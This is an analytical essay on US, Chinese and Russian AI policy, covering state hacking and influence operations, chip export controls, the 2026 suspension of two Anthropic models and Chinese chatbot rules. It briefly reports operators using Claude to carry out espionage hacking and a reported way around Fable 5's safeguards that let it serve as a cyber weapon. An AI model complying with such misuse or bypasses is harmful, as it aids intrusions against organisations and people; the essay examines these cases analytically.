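The missing evidence weakens the attribution to China more than the description of what Claude did. Anthropic could see the operators' instructions and Claude's responses on its own service, but it needed other evidence to connect the operators to a government. It claims high confidence in the attribution but has published no such evidence. In September 2026, by contrast, it listed indicators for GTG-20006, the Russian group.

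The Stack also quotes a well-known researcher, the Grugq, who asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic's Claude if China was doing so well in AI. They may have thought Claude was better, and spies don't have to use domestic products.

The day after Anthropic made the accusation, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he wasn't familiar with the details but called it groundless, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). He had a point about the published evidence, but his denial isn't informative because he said he didn't know the details.

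Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and closed accounts as it found them, which stopped the group's use of Claude. In its report, the company argues that AI development should continue despite misuse on this scale because defenders need the same abilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the models, though the argument may still be right.

A second Chinese case shows how hard it can be to tell a state operation from a private one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, had targeted about 50 organisations around the world. It calls their work espionage and says that the material they collected, such as public American military documents, matched the priorities of state intelligence. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security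 company, and all of the group's hands-on intrusions were against victims inside China. This behaviour is consistent with students working for the state or trying to impress an employer.

### Router botnets and the companies behind them

The case against China is much stronger for router botnets, because American courts have authorised operations against them and outside researchers have studied the infected devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes a December 2023 operation in which the FBI deleted the KV Botnet malware from hundreds of American routers. Most were Cisco and Netgear models so old that they no longer received security updates. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used the routers to hide the origin of its attacks. Its targets included communications, energy, transport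 and water systems, and the FBI's director said the hackers were preparing to cause real-world harm in a conflict.

Another group, Flax Typhoon, had a far larger botnet, with more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other consumer devices when the FBI disabled it in September 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* says that Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, ran the botnet and gave customers an online application for controlling the infected devices. During the takedown, somebody flooded the FBI's servers with traffic but failed to stop the operation.

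Neither announcement mentions AI. The takedowns did not stop Volt Typhoon for long. The group began building a replacement, Silent Train, before it lost the KV Botnet, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). It assembled a short chain of hacked devices for each session and then took it apart, so investigators had no permanent network to map. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that the hackers could build a new chain in under two minutes. The lead researcher, Michael Horka of the telecommunications company Lumen, warned that his team had not seen all of Volt Typhoon's activity.

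Integrity Technology Group also continued operating. In October 2026 the FBI seized seven web domains that served two of its hacking tools, one of which was still running in March, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026). Two months earlier, American officials had acted against QTFY, a group operating through a company in Nanjing. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* lists the Department of Energy, NASA and the Federal Reserve among the organisations QTFY broke into. The group had also tried and failed to enter an American election system in June.

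American prosecutors say that Integrity Technology Group holds Chinese government contracts and that the government funded the company behind QTFY. These companies have closer ties to the state than the Russian criminals Levashov and Bogachev appear to have had. A contract also leaves more evidence than a criminal's informal understanding with the police.

China may have admitted to being behind Volt Typhoon. The security writer Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in December 2024 linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", and the report relies on unnamed sources, so the Americans may have read more into the remarks than the Chinese intended. SecurityWeek reports that American officials took the attacks as a warning to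 stay out. Earlier in 2024, a Chinese government cybersecurity centre had claimed that the United States invented Volt Typhoon.

If the Journal's account is right, Chinese officials told American diplomats that Taiwan was the reason for a covert operation. A similar statement about AI could support the idea that such operations drive AI diplomacy, but this one concerned Taiwan.

### Chinese fake accounts, planned and real

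The best-known evidence of Chinese plans for AI-run personas comes from leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described them in the New York Times in August 2025. The documents outline a system that would study individuals and send them tailored messages through realistic fake accounts. GoLaxy had also gathered profiles of at least 117 members of Congress.

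The papers refer to work in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but they don't show a campaign in the United States. GoLaxy denied running a bot network. The profiles are good evidence that it collected data on American politicians, but its descriptions of what the personas could do resemble sales material. They deserve the same doubt as the view counts that Russia's Social Design Agency gave its clients.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides better evidence of actual use. It describes a ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI connects to Chinese law enforcement, who asked for help with reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The operations harassed Chinese dissidents at home and abroad, and one campaign attacked Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI matched some of the user's claims to material online. For example, the user described spreading a fake obituary of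 the dissident Jie Lijian, and VOA's Chinese service had reported a wave of such obituaries in 2023.

According to the user, AI helped with monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. The teams mostly ran open-weight models themselves, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. AI had not replaced the staff, and the user reported 300 operators in a single province, nearly four times as many as the Internet Research Agency had working on the United States in 2016.

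Few people saw the results. The user's unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. The videos OpenAI found on one of the anti-Takaichi YouTube channels had at most four views each. But the operators also wanted to silence people, and harassment can do that without an audience. The user claimed that some dissidents had become less active or given up altogether. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, and the accounts of several targets were still active in late November 2025.

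OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another campaign, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts against new data centres in the United States. Such a campaign could in principle slow a rival's AI development by turning its public against building them. But even if the posts came from China, the government may not have ordered them. OpenAI also has a large stake in getting data centres built, so it benefits if people think the opposition is foreign. Many Americans object to data centres near their homes for reasons of their own, such as electricity prices.

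### What the United States has done

The American military's action against Russia's Internet Research Agency is the clearest case of one of the three powers disabling another's computers to stop propaganda. The Washington Post reported in February 2019 that US Cyber Command had cut off the agency's internet access on the day of the November 2018 midterm elections and for about a day afterwards. The Post relied on unnamed officials, but Donald Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorised the operation, which makes the attribution stronger than for any Chinese operation.

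The effect is less certain. A news site in Prigozhin's group acknowledged that an attack around the same time had damaged some of its equipment, but said it had not stopped its work. Either way, the interruption was short, and the operation targeted people typing posts, with no AI system involved. The FBI had needed a judge's approval for the botnet takedowns on American soil, whereas Cyber Command acted abroad with the president's approval.

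The United States has also run fake accounts. In August 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice*, an analysis of accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The accounts posed as independent news outlets and ordinary people, mainly in the Middle East and Central Asia. They promoted American interests and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Some of the accounts used AI-generated faces, as Meliorator's operators did later.

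These accounts were no more popular than most of their Russian and Chinese counterparts. The average tweet in the data got about half a like, and the two most-followed accounts openly stated their connection to the US military. Graphika and Stanford did not name the organisation responsible for the covert accounts. That November, Meta, which had information about who ran the accounts on its platforms, said it had found links to people associated with the American military.

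In June 2024, Reuters exposed a more dangerous campaign, in which the American military used fake accounts during the pandemic to discredit Sinovac, a Chinese vaccine, in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former officials. The campaign later spread to Muslim audiences elsewhere, with the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork. It ran from 2020 to 2021, when many people in its audience could not easily get a Western vaccine instead.

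A senior defence official acknowledged the campaign to Reuters, and the Pentagon later admitted it to the Philippine government. Publicly, the Pentagon said China had falsely blamed the United States for spreading the virus. Nobody has measured how many people refused a vaccine because of the posts, but anyone who believed them risked far more harm than from a typical political meme. Reuters' evidence doesn't suggest that AI wrote the posts.

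American special forces have sought technology for creating convincing fake people online and AI agents for influencing foreign audiences, according to procurement papers from 2024 and 2025 described by The Intercept. The papers list what the forces wanted, so by the standard applied to GoLaxy they are evidence of intent but not of use.

The AI companies' 2026 reports add little about American use. Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other places, but lists none as originating in the United States or China. This is weak evidence that neither country uses AI for propaganda. OpenAI's Chinese user described teams running their own models, and an American unit could use a model on a classified network, where a company's ordinary abuse monitoring might not reach.

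### China's accusations against the NSA

China has published accusations against the National Security Agency (NSA), the American service that intercepts communications and hacks foreign networks. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. It also said the NSA had stolen data from employees' phones in 2022 through flaws in a foreign brand's messaging service (Fortune, 2025). The ministry warned that damage to the centre could have disrupted communications, finance and the power supply.

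China's national computer emergency centre published a technical analysis at the same time, describing the malicious programs and comparing them with known NSA tools. Outsiders can't inspect the centre's computers, but the analysis contained more technical evidence than Anthropic had offered for GTG-1002.

Police in Harbin made another accusation in April 2025, naming three people who they said were American agents and had taken part in cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games, according to China Youth Daily's *Spokesperson's Remarks|China urges U.S. to stop any attack including cyberattack* (2025). The public case against the three is much less detailed than American indictments of Russian and Chinese hackers, which usually describe what each named suspect did.

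China's most detailed hacking case against the United States, from 2022, concerns Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. Chinese investigators said that code from the attack matched NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2016 and 2017. They also said the attackers worked American office hours and took American holidays off. Western companies rely on the same kinds of evidence to attribute attacks, but anyone could have reused these tools after the leak.

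The general accusation is easy to believe, because documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had broken into the networks of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The particular accusations are plausible but unconfirmed, and the NSA's usual silence isn't evidence for or against them.

### Who gets caught, and by whom

| Operation | Apparent purpose | Known role of AI | Best public evidence of who did it |
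|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Espionage | Most of the hacking, by Anthropic's estimate | Anthropic's word |
| Volt Typhoon | Preparing to disrupt American infrastructure | None reported | FBI operation, company research and a reported private hint |
| "Cyber special operations" | Silencing critics and discrediting politicians | Monitoring, translation and writing | One user's records, partly matched to online posts |
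| Internet Research Agency cut-off | Stopping propaganda during an election | None reported | Confirmation by the president |
| Pro-Western fake accounts | Influencing foreign opinion | Some profile pictures | Platform data and Meta's attribution |
| Campaign against Sinovac | Damaging China's reputation | None reported | Interviews and a Pentagon admission |
| Time centre intrusion | Espionage, possibly sabotage | None reported | Chinese technical analysis |

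American officials have admitted more than Chinese ones, mostly after reporters or researchers had already found something. The public learned of the Pentagon's vaccine campaign about three years after it ended, and from Reuters rather than the Pentagon. Reuters could interview former American officials and publish what they said, while a reporter in Beijing who did the same with former Ministry of State Security officials would risk prison. A free press therefore makes some American operations easier to discover than Chinese ones.

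Most public evidence of covert operations online comes from Western companies and agencies, whose customers and colleagues include Western governments. This biases the evidence, because they have good reasons to look for Chinese and Russian hackers and few to expose an operation by the NSA. OpenAI's June report says that it aims to help people disrupt "foreign threat actors", which excludes the American government. Chinese companies do accuse the NSA, but they depend on a government that wants such accusations.

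Money also affects which victims security companies report on. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay found in *A tale of two cybers* (2020) that commercial security reports give little coverage to attacks on civil society, such as activists and human rights groups, who can rarely pay for protection. The harassment of Chinese dissidents is one such attack, and OpenAI learned of the "cyber special operations" largely because one participant used ChatGPT for office work.

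The number of published cases therefore can't show which country runs the most operations or uses the most AI. Officials in Washington and Beijing also know of operations that the public doesn't. Some of these operations may have influenced what the officials want from talks about AI, but outsiders can't test that without an official disclosure or a leak.

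## American limits on chips and on access to models

American officials rarely say which covert operations, if any, influence their AI policy, but they are open about its aim. The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". In it, the administration told federal agencies to remove rules that slow AI down; speed up permits for data centres; help American firms sell chips, models and software to friendly countries; and enforce controls on chip sales to adversaries more strictly.

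The American goals of developing AI quickly and denying rivals access to chips and models sometimes conflict. The plan encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, which anyone in China or Russia can download. Chip companies also want to sell to China, and Trump, who rejects international regulation of AI, has at times let them.

### How a threshold sorts two chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some equipment for making the chips. BIS says the aim is to keep China from buying or making advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

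A chip needed a licence under the 2022 rule if it passed two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

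Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same computing speed and score but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second, a third lower. The A800 needed no licence.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS replaced link speed with performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. The A800 now needed a licence because its processing score alone was above 4,800. The new rule also extended licensing to 43 countries to make it harder to send chips to China through other countries.

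Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. It scores about 2,400, against 15,800 for the H100, but its memory is faster. Memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can answer, so the H20 ran models much better than you would expect from its score.

Later rules focused on how chips are made. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. In January 2025 BIS introduced further checks for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A few months earlier, a chip made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had turned up in a product from Huawei, which was under American sanctions.

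### Why Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 and H200

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then said in July that it would license them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

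That December Trump agreed to sales of the H200 as well, in return for a 25% share of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit. The argument for selling the H20 had been that it was weak, which was not true of the H200, whose score is more than six times as high. The administration still held back Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Few H200 sales followed at first. Nvidia's finance chief said in February 2026 that Washington had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and didn't know whether Beijing would allow the chips in. Reuters had reported in January that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep H200s out. Beijing had a reason to refuse the chips if Washington hoped they would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

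Washington has also used export controls to bargain with China. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, to any firm they owned by at least 50%. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, reports that BIS suspended this rule in November after trade talks with China. Washington probably did not think the rule was essential to its security, since it gave the rule up so quickly.

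### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The October 2023 rule covered exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't specify whether this included rented computing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Associated Press report *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (WFTV, 2026) cites experts who say this loophole helped China use billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

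BIS moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s or H200s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both can be right, because 12 million divided by 750 is 16,000, close to an H100's score, and divided by 330 is about 36,000, close to a Blackwell chip's.

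The limit is far below what a company needs to train a frontier model. It applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so in principle a company could stay under it by renting smaller amounts in unconnected data centres. That would work poorly for training a large model but might be good enough for running a finished one.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers anyone who uses the chips to train models for a restricted company, and that data centres already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*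 (2026).

BIS claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which is hard to reconcile with its own conduct. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026.

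BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the new rule, which suggests disagreement inside the administration. In a post quoted by VOA, Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, instead attributes the rule to the scandal around Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned the week before, after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman. According to the New York Times, American authorities believe Chinese intelligence recruited her, but China rejects that report. Doshi is inferring the link between the scandal and the rule, and even if he is right, the alleged operation involved a person close to a chip executive rather than a botnet or fake accounts.

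China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Both ministries said the rule went against what the two governments had agreed.

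### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 Washington applied export controls to the use of AI models for the first time. In a letter on 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either of its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

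The letter gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the two competing explanations. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that allowed the model to be used as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws.

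Anthropic added in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It warned that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic was losing business, so it had a strong reason to play the problem down. However, it also said that safeguards no one could bypass were probably impossible for now. If so, a single bypass is a weak reason to withdraw a model unless the bypass allows something seriously harmful.

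Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground does not readily explain why the letter excludes a Canadian engineer.

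A harder problem for the government is whether using a model counts as an export. Someone abroad who asks Fable a question receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government could cite the risk of distillation to argue that access is an export. But BIS has said that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Its rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States also exempt finished software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

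An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), his letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the company also added software to block harmful hacking requests, and that some ordinary programming tasks temporarily went to an older model as a result.

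The order was a shutdown in the sense that it stopped a running system for 18 days, but it didn't forbid Anthropic to train new models. It was also the nearest an American official had come to restricting an AI model because of foreign spies, since Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence, though he didn't name any spying operation. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report came from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

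### The distillation dispute

Washington also accuses Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. In April 2026 the White House blamed China for "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, according to Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations, as Güldoğan (2026) reports in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*.

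In September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek and Alibaba among the companies responsible. Their advisory, described in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, says Chinese firms reach American models through "transfer stations", grey-market middlemen who get around the blocks on users in China. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these firms' development.

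Anthropic has published the most specific figures. It says three Chinese labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In February it attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000, or 1%, to DeepSeek. The figures are good evidence that distillation happened, if Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, but poor evidence that it was the core of DeepSeek's work. The agencies may, however, have information about other models and later months.

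China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a "deliberate attack" on the country's progress in AI. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, credited China's strength in science and technology and called for more cooperation. Neither addressed the accounts or the transfer stations. A company can do good research and also train on a rival's answers, so China's reply could be largely true without refuting the charge.

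The United States sanctioned five Chinese firms in October over the copying of AI secrets from Google. The sanctions followed the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than 2,000 pages of those secrets and founded a start-up in Shanghai. AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the economic espionage charges against him and sentenced him to 12 months. Four of the firms were MiraclePlus, which invests in start-ups, and its affiliates. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

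Around the same time, Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned both measures but still urged the United States to "make good use" of the two countries' new AI dialogue. At least in public, Beijing was prepared to stay in the talks and raise its complaints there.

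### Russia's wider ban

The controls on Russia go much further than those on China. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States restricted even fairly ordinary chips, including many made abroad with American technology or equipment. More than 30 other governments adopted similar controls. In late 2023 the United States also threatened to punish foreign banks that financed purchases for Russia's arms industry. The Treasury's sanctions now cover some cloud services, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing applies to both Russian and Chinese companies.

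Investigators keep finding Western chips in Russian missiles and drones. A missile needs only a few cheap chips, which a trader can easily hide in an ordinary shipment of electronics. Frontier AI needs expensive chips in bulk, plus a supplier to maintain them. The controls have therefore probably hurt Russian AI more than Russian missile production, and the steep fall in Russia's imports of AI chips supports this. But most of the remaining imports come from China and Hong Kong, and Russian companies also use Chinese models, so the effect of the controls depends heavily on what the Chinese government allows.

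### Have the controls slowed China?

The strongest evidence that the controls work is a 2024 statement by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy. Chinese companies' small share of the world's AI computing also suggests a shortage.

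Chinese factories had not replaced the chips that American controls blocked. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending his own controls, and some outside analysts expected several times as many, but Nvidia was selling millions. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory probably matter more here than those on finished chips, because they limit what China can build.

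Smuggling is the clearest failure of the chip controls. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the 660,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch estimates had reached China illegally. If that estimate is even roughly right, prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade. But smuggled chips cost more than legal ones, because smugglers charge for the risk, and buyers can't easily get them repaired.

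The evidence from the gap between American and Chinese models is more mixed. A lag of four to eight months is small for a country with so little computing power. But ChinaTalk's rough estimate implies that the chip shortage does slow China down, and that distillation and other borrowing make up about half of the lost time. This would explain why Washington moved on from restricting chips to restricting access to models, and it suggests that cutting off distillation might slow China more than another chip rule would.

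Critics argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this case for years, and his company stood to gain from looser controls. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* also say the restrictions won't stop the country's steady progress in AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Chinese government's threats of countermeasures, unless the controls harm China without stopping its progress.

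China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority of its industrial plan the following year. The controls probably made that policy more urgent and brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. In 2025, after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, which also counts against the idea that open sales would have kept China dependent.

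## Chinese and Russian policy on AI at home

Beijing wants to rely less on Nvidia, and Putin wants AI models that no foreign company can withdraw. Both governments are trying to get AI into as much of the economy as possible while controlling the answers their citizens get from it. China has detailed AI rules and strong domestic models to apply them to. Russia adopted its first AI law only in July 2026, and much of the AI its companies use is Chinese.

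### How a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, started a register of recommendation algorithms in March 2022. In August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI extended regulation to chatbots. These rules apply only to services offered to the public in China. A laboratory can train a model and use it internally without following them, so the state restricts the release of AI much more than its development.

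The measures require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid calls to overthrow the state or split the country, as well as pornography, ethnic hatred and harmful falsehoods. An earlier draft would have required everything a chatbot wrote to be true and accurate, which no language model can achieve. Under the final text, companies need only take effective steps to improve accuracy.

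Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, runs on a model that was in the first group the CAC cleared, at the end of August 2023. ByteDance hasn't published its application, but the rules and a technical standard first issued in February 2024 set out what a chatbot like Doubao has to go through:

1. The company samples its training data and drops any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
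2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and puts 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It also tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history.
4. The company sends its test results, question bank and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the CAC, which runs its own tests and passes the application to Beijing.
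5. After approval, the company displays its registration number and opens the service. If users get illegal answers, it must stop them, adjust the model and report to the authorities.

Because refusals are limited, a chatbot must answer some political questions acceptably to pass. A company can't simply build one that declines to discuss politics at all.

Registration doesn't seem to have kept many products off the market. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

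Since September 2025 companies have also had to label what their models produce. One label is visible or audible to the user, and another is in the file's metadata, where social media platforms must check for it. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. This could help investigators trace a fake video made with a registered Chinese service, but not one made by an operator who runs an open-weight model privately, as the teams behind China's "cyber special operations" reportedly did.

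### The companions that went offline in July 2026

In April 2026 the CAC issued rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and offer "sustained emotional interaction". *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the rules exclude customer service bots, workplace assistants and tools for education and research, unless these also offer such interaction. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that companies must warn users about excessive use and step in when someone appears addicted. They may not train models on sensitive conversations or offer content that encourages users to depend on the service at the expense of real relationships.

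Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, announced that it would withdraw its customised "agents" on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Alibaba's Qwen began withdrawing its own five days earlier, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so in June. Most of these products were chatbots with a fixed name and manner, such as a tutor or a companion, so they weren't necessarily AI agents in the technical sense. The companies withdrew only this feature and kept their general chatbots.

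The rules did not ban AI companions outright. Doubao told its users only that it was making "product function adjustments". Liu Dingding, an internet analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), thought the companies wanted to prevent abuse and to spend less on a feature that earned little. Checking a vast number of user-created characters for signs of addiction would have been expensive, so the new duties may have made the feature not worth keeping. Some users objected on the social network Weibo that they were losing long-standing companions.

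### Protection or censorship?

Chinese officials present such rules as protection, and the July rules respond to risks that include addiction, leaks of private information and harm to mental health. Regulators elsewhere have the same worries. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Chinese rules as the world's first of their kind, but since January California has required providers of AI companions to block conversations about suicide and self-harm. This earlier action by a democratic state makes it more likely that the Chinese concern about vulnerable users is genuine.

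The argument that the rules are mainly censorship is based on when they apply. A company has to register a chatbot if the service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people, criteria that describe political influence better than danger to users. The risks cited for the July rules also include extremist ideas, and it is hard for censors to monitor a companion chatbot's private conversations with millions of people about their troubles.

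The 31 risks in the technical standard include some of each. Eight come under core socialist values, ranging from promoting terrorism to damaging the country's image. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the others concern business secrets, privacy and other people's rights. A regulator interested only in safety would have no reason to test for damage to China's image, and would probably test more carefully whether a model can help someone break into a network, since GLM-5.2 did so well in CAISI's hacking tests. The Chinese government's AI safety framework of September 2025 does discuss weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

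China's binding rules mix real consumer protection with political control and barely address the dangers of the most capable models. They are also weak evidence that covert operations drive AI policy, because the stated reasons for the July rules concern effects on Chinese users. Fear of foreign influence could explain the political tests, but the Communist Party censored the internet for the same domestic reasons long before chatbots existed.

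### Promoting AI at home and abroad

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to put AI into almost everything. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan also supports open-source development, for instance by encouraging universities to give students credit for contributions.

Open-weight models suit a country that is short of chips, because foreign users supply their own computing power. They also spread Chinese technology to companies that might otherwise pay an American supplier. But Beijing loses control when models are released this way. A downloaded model keeps its trained habits but not the keyword filters around a service like Doubao, and anyone who downloads it can retrain it. Beijing's support may also have limits, since the Russian business site RB.ru (2026) reports that China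 may restrict foreigners' access to future models.

In July 2025, three days after Washington published "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan calls for shared technical standards, open-source cooperation, a central role for the United Nations and help for developing countries in building data centres and training staff. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Neither the plan nor the organization would prevent anyone from training AI models.

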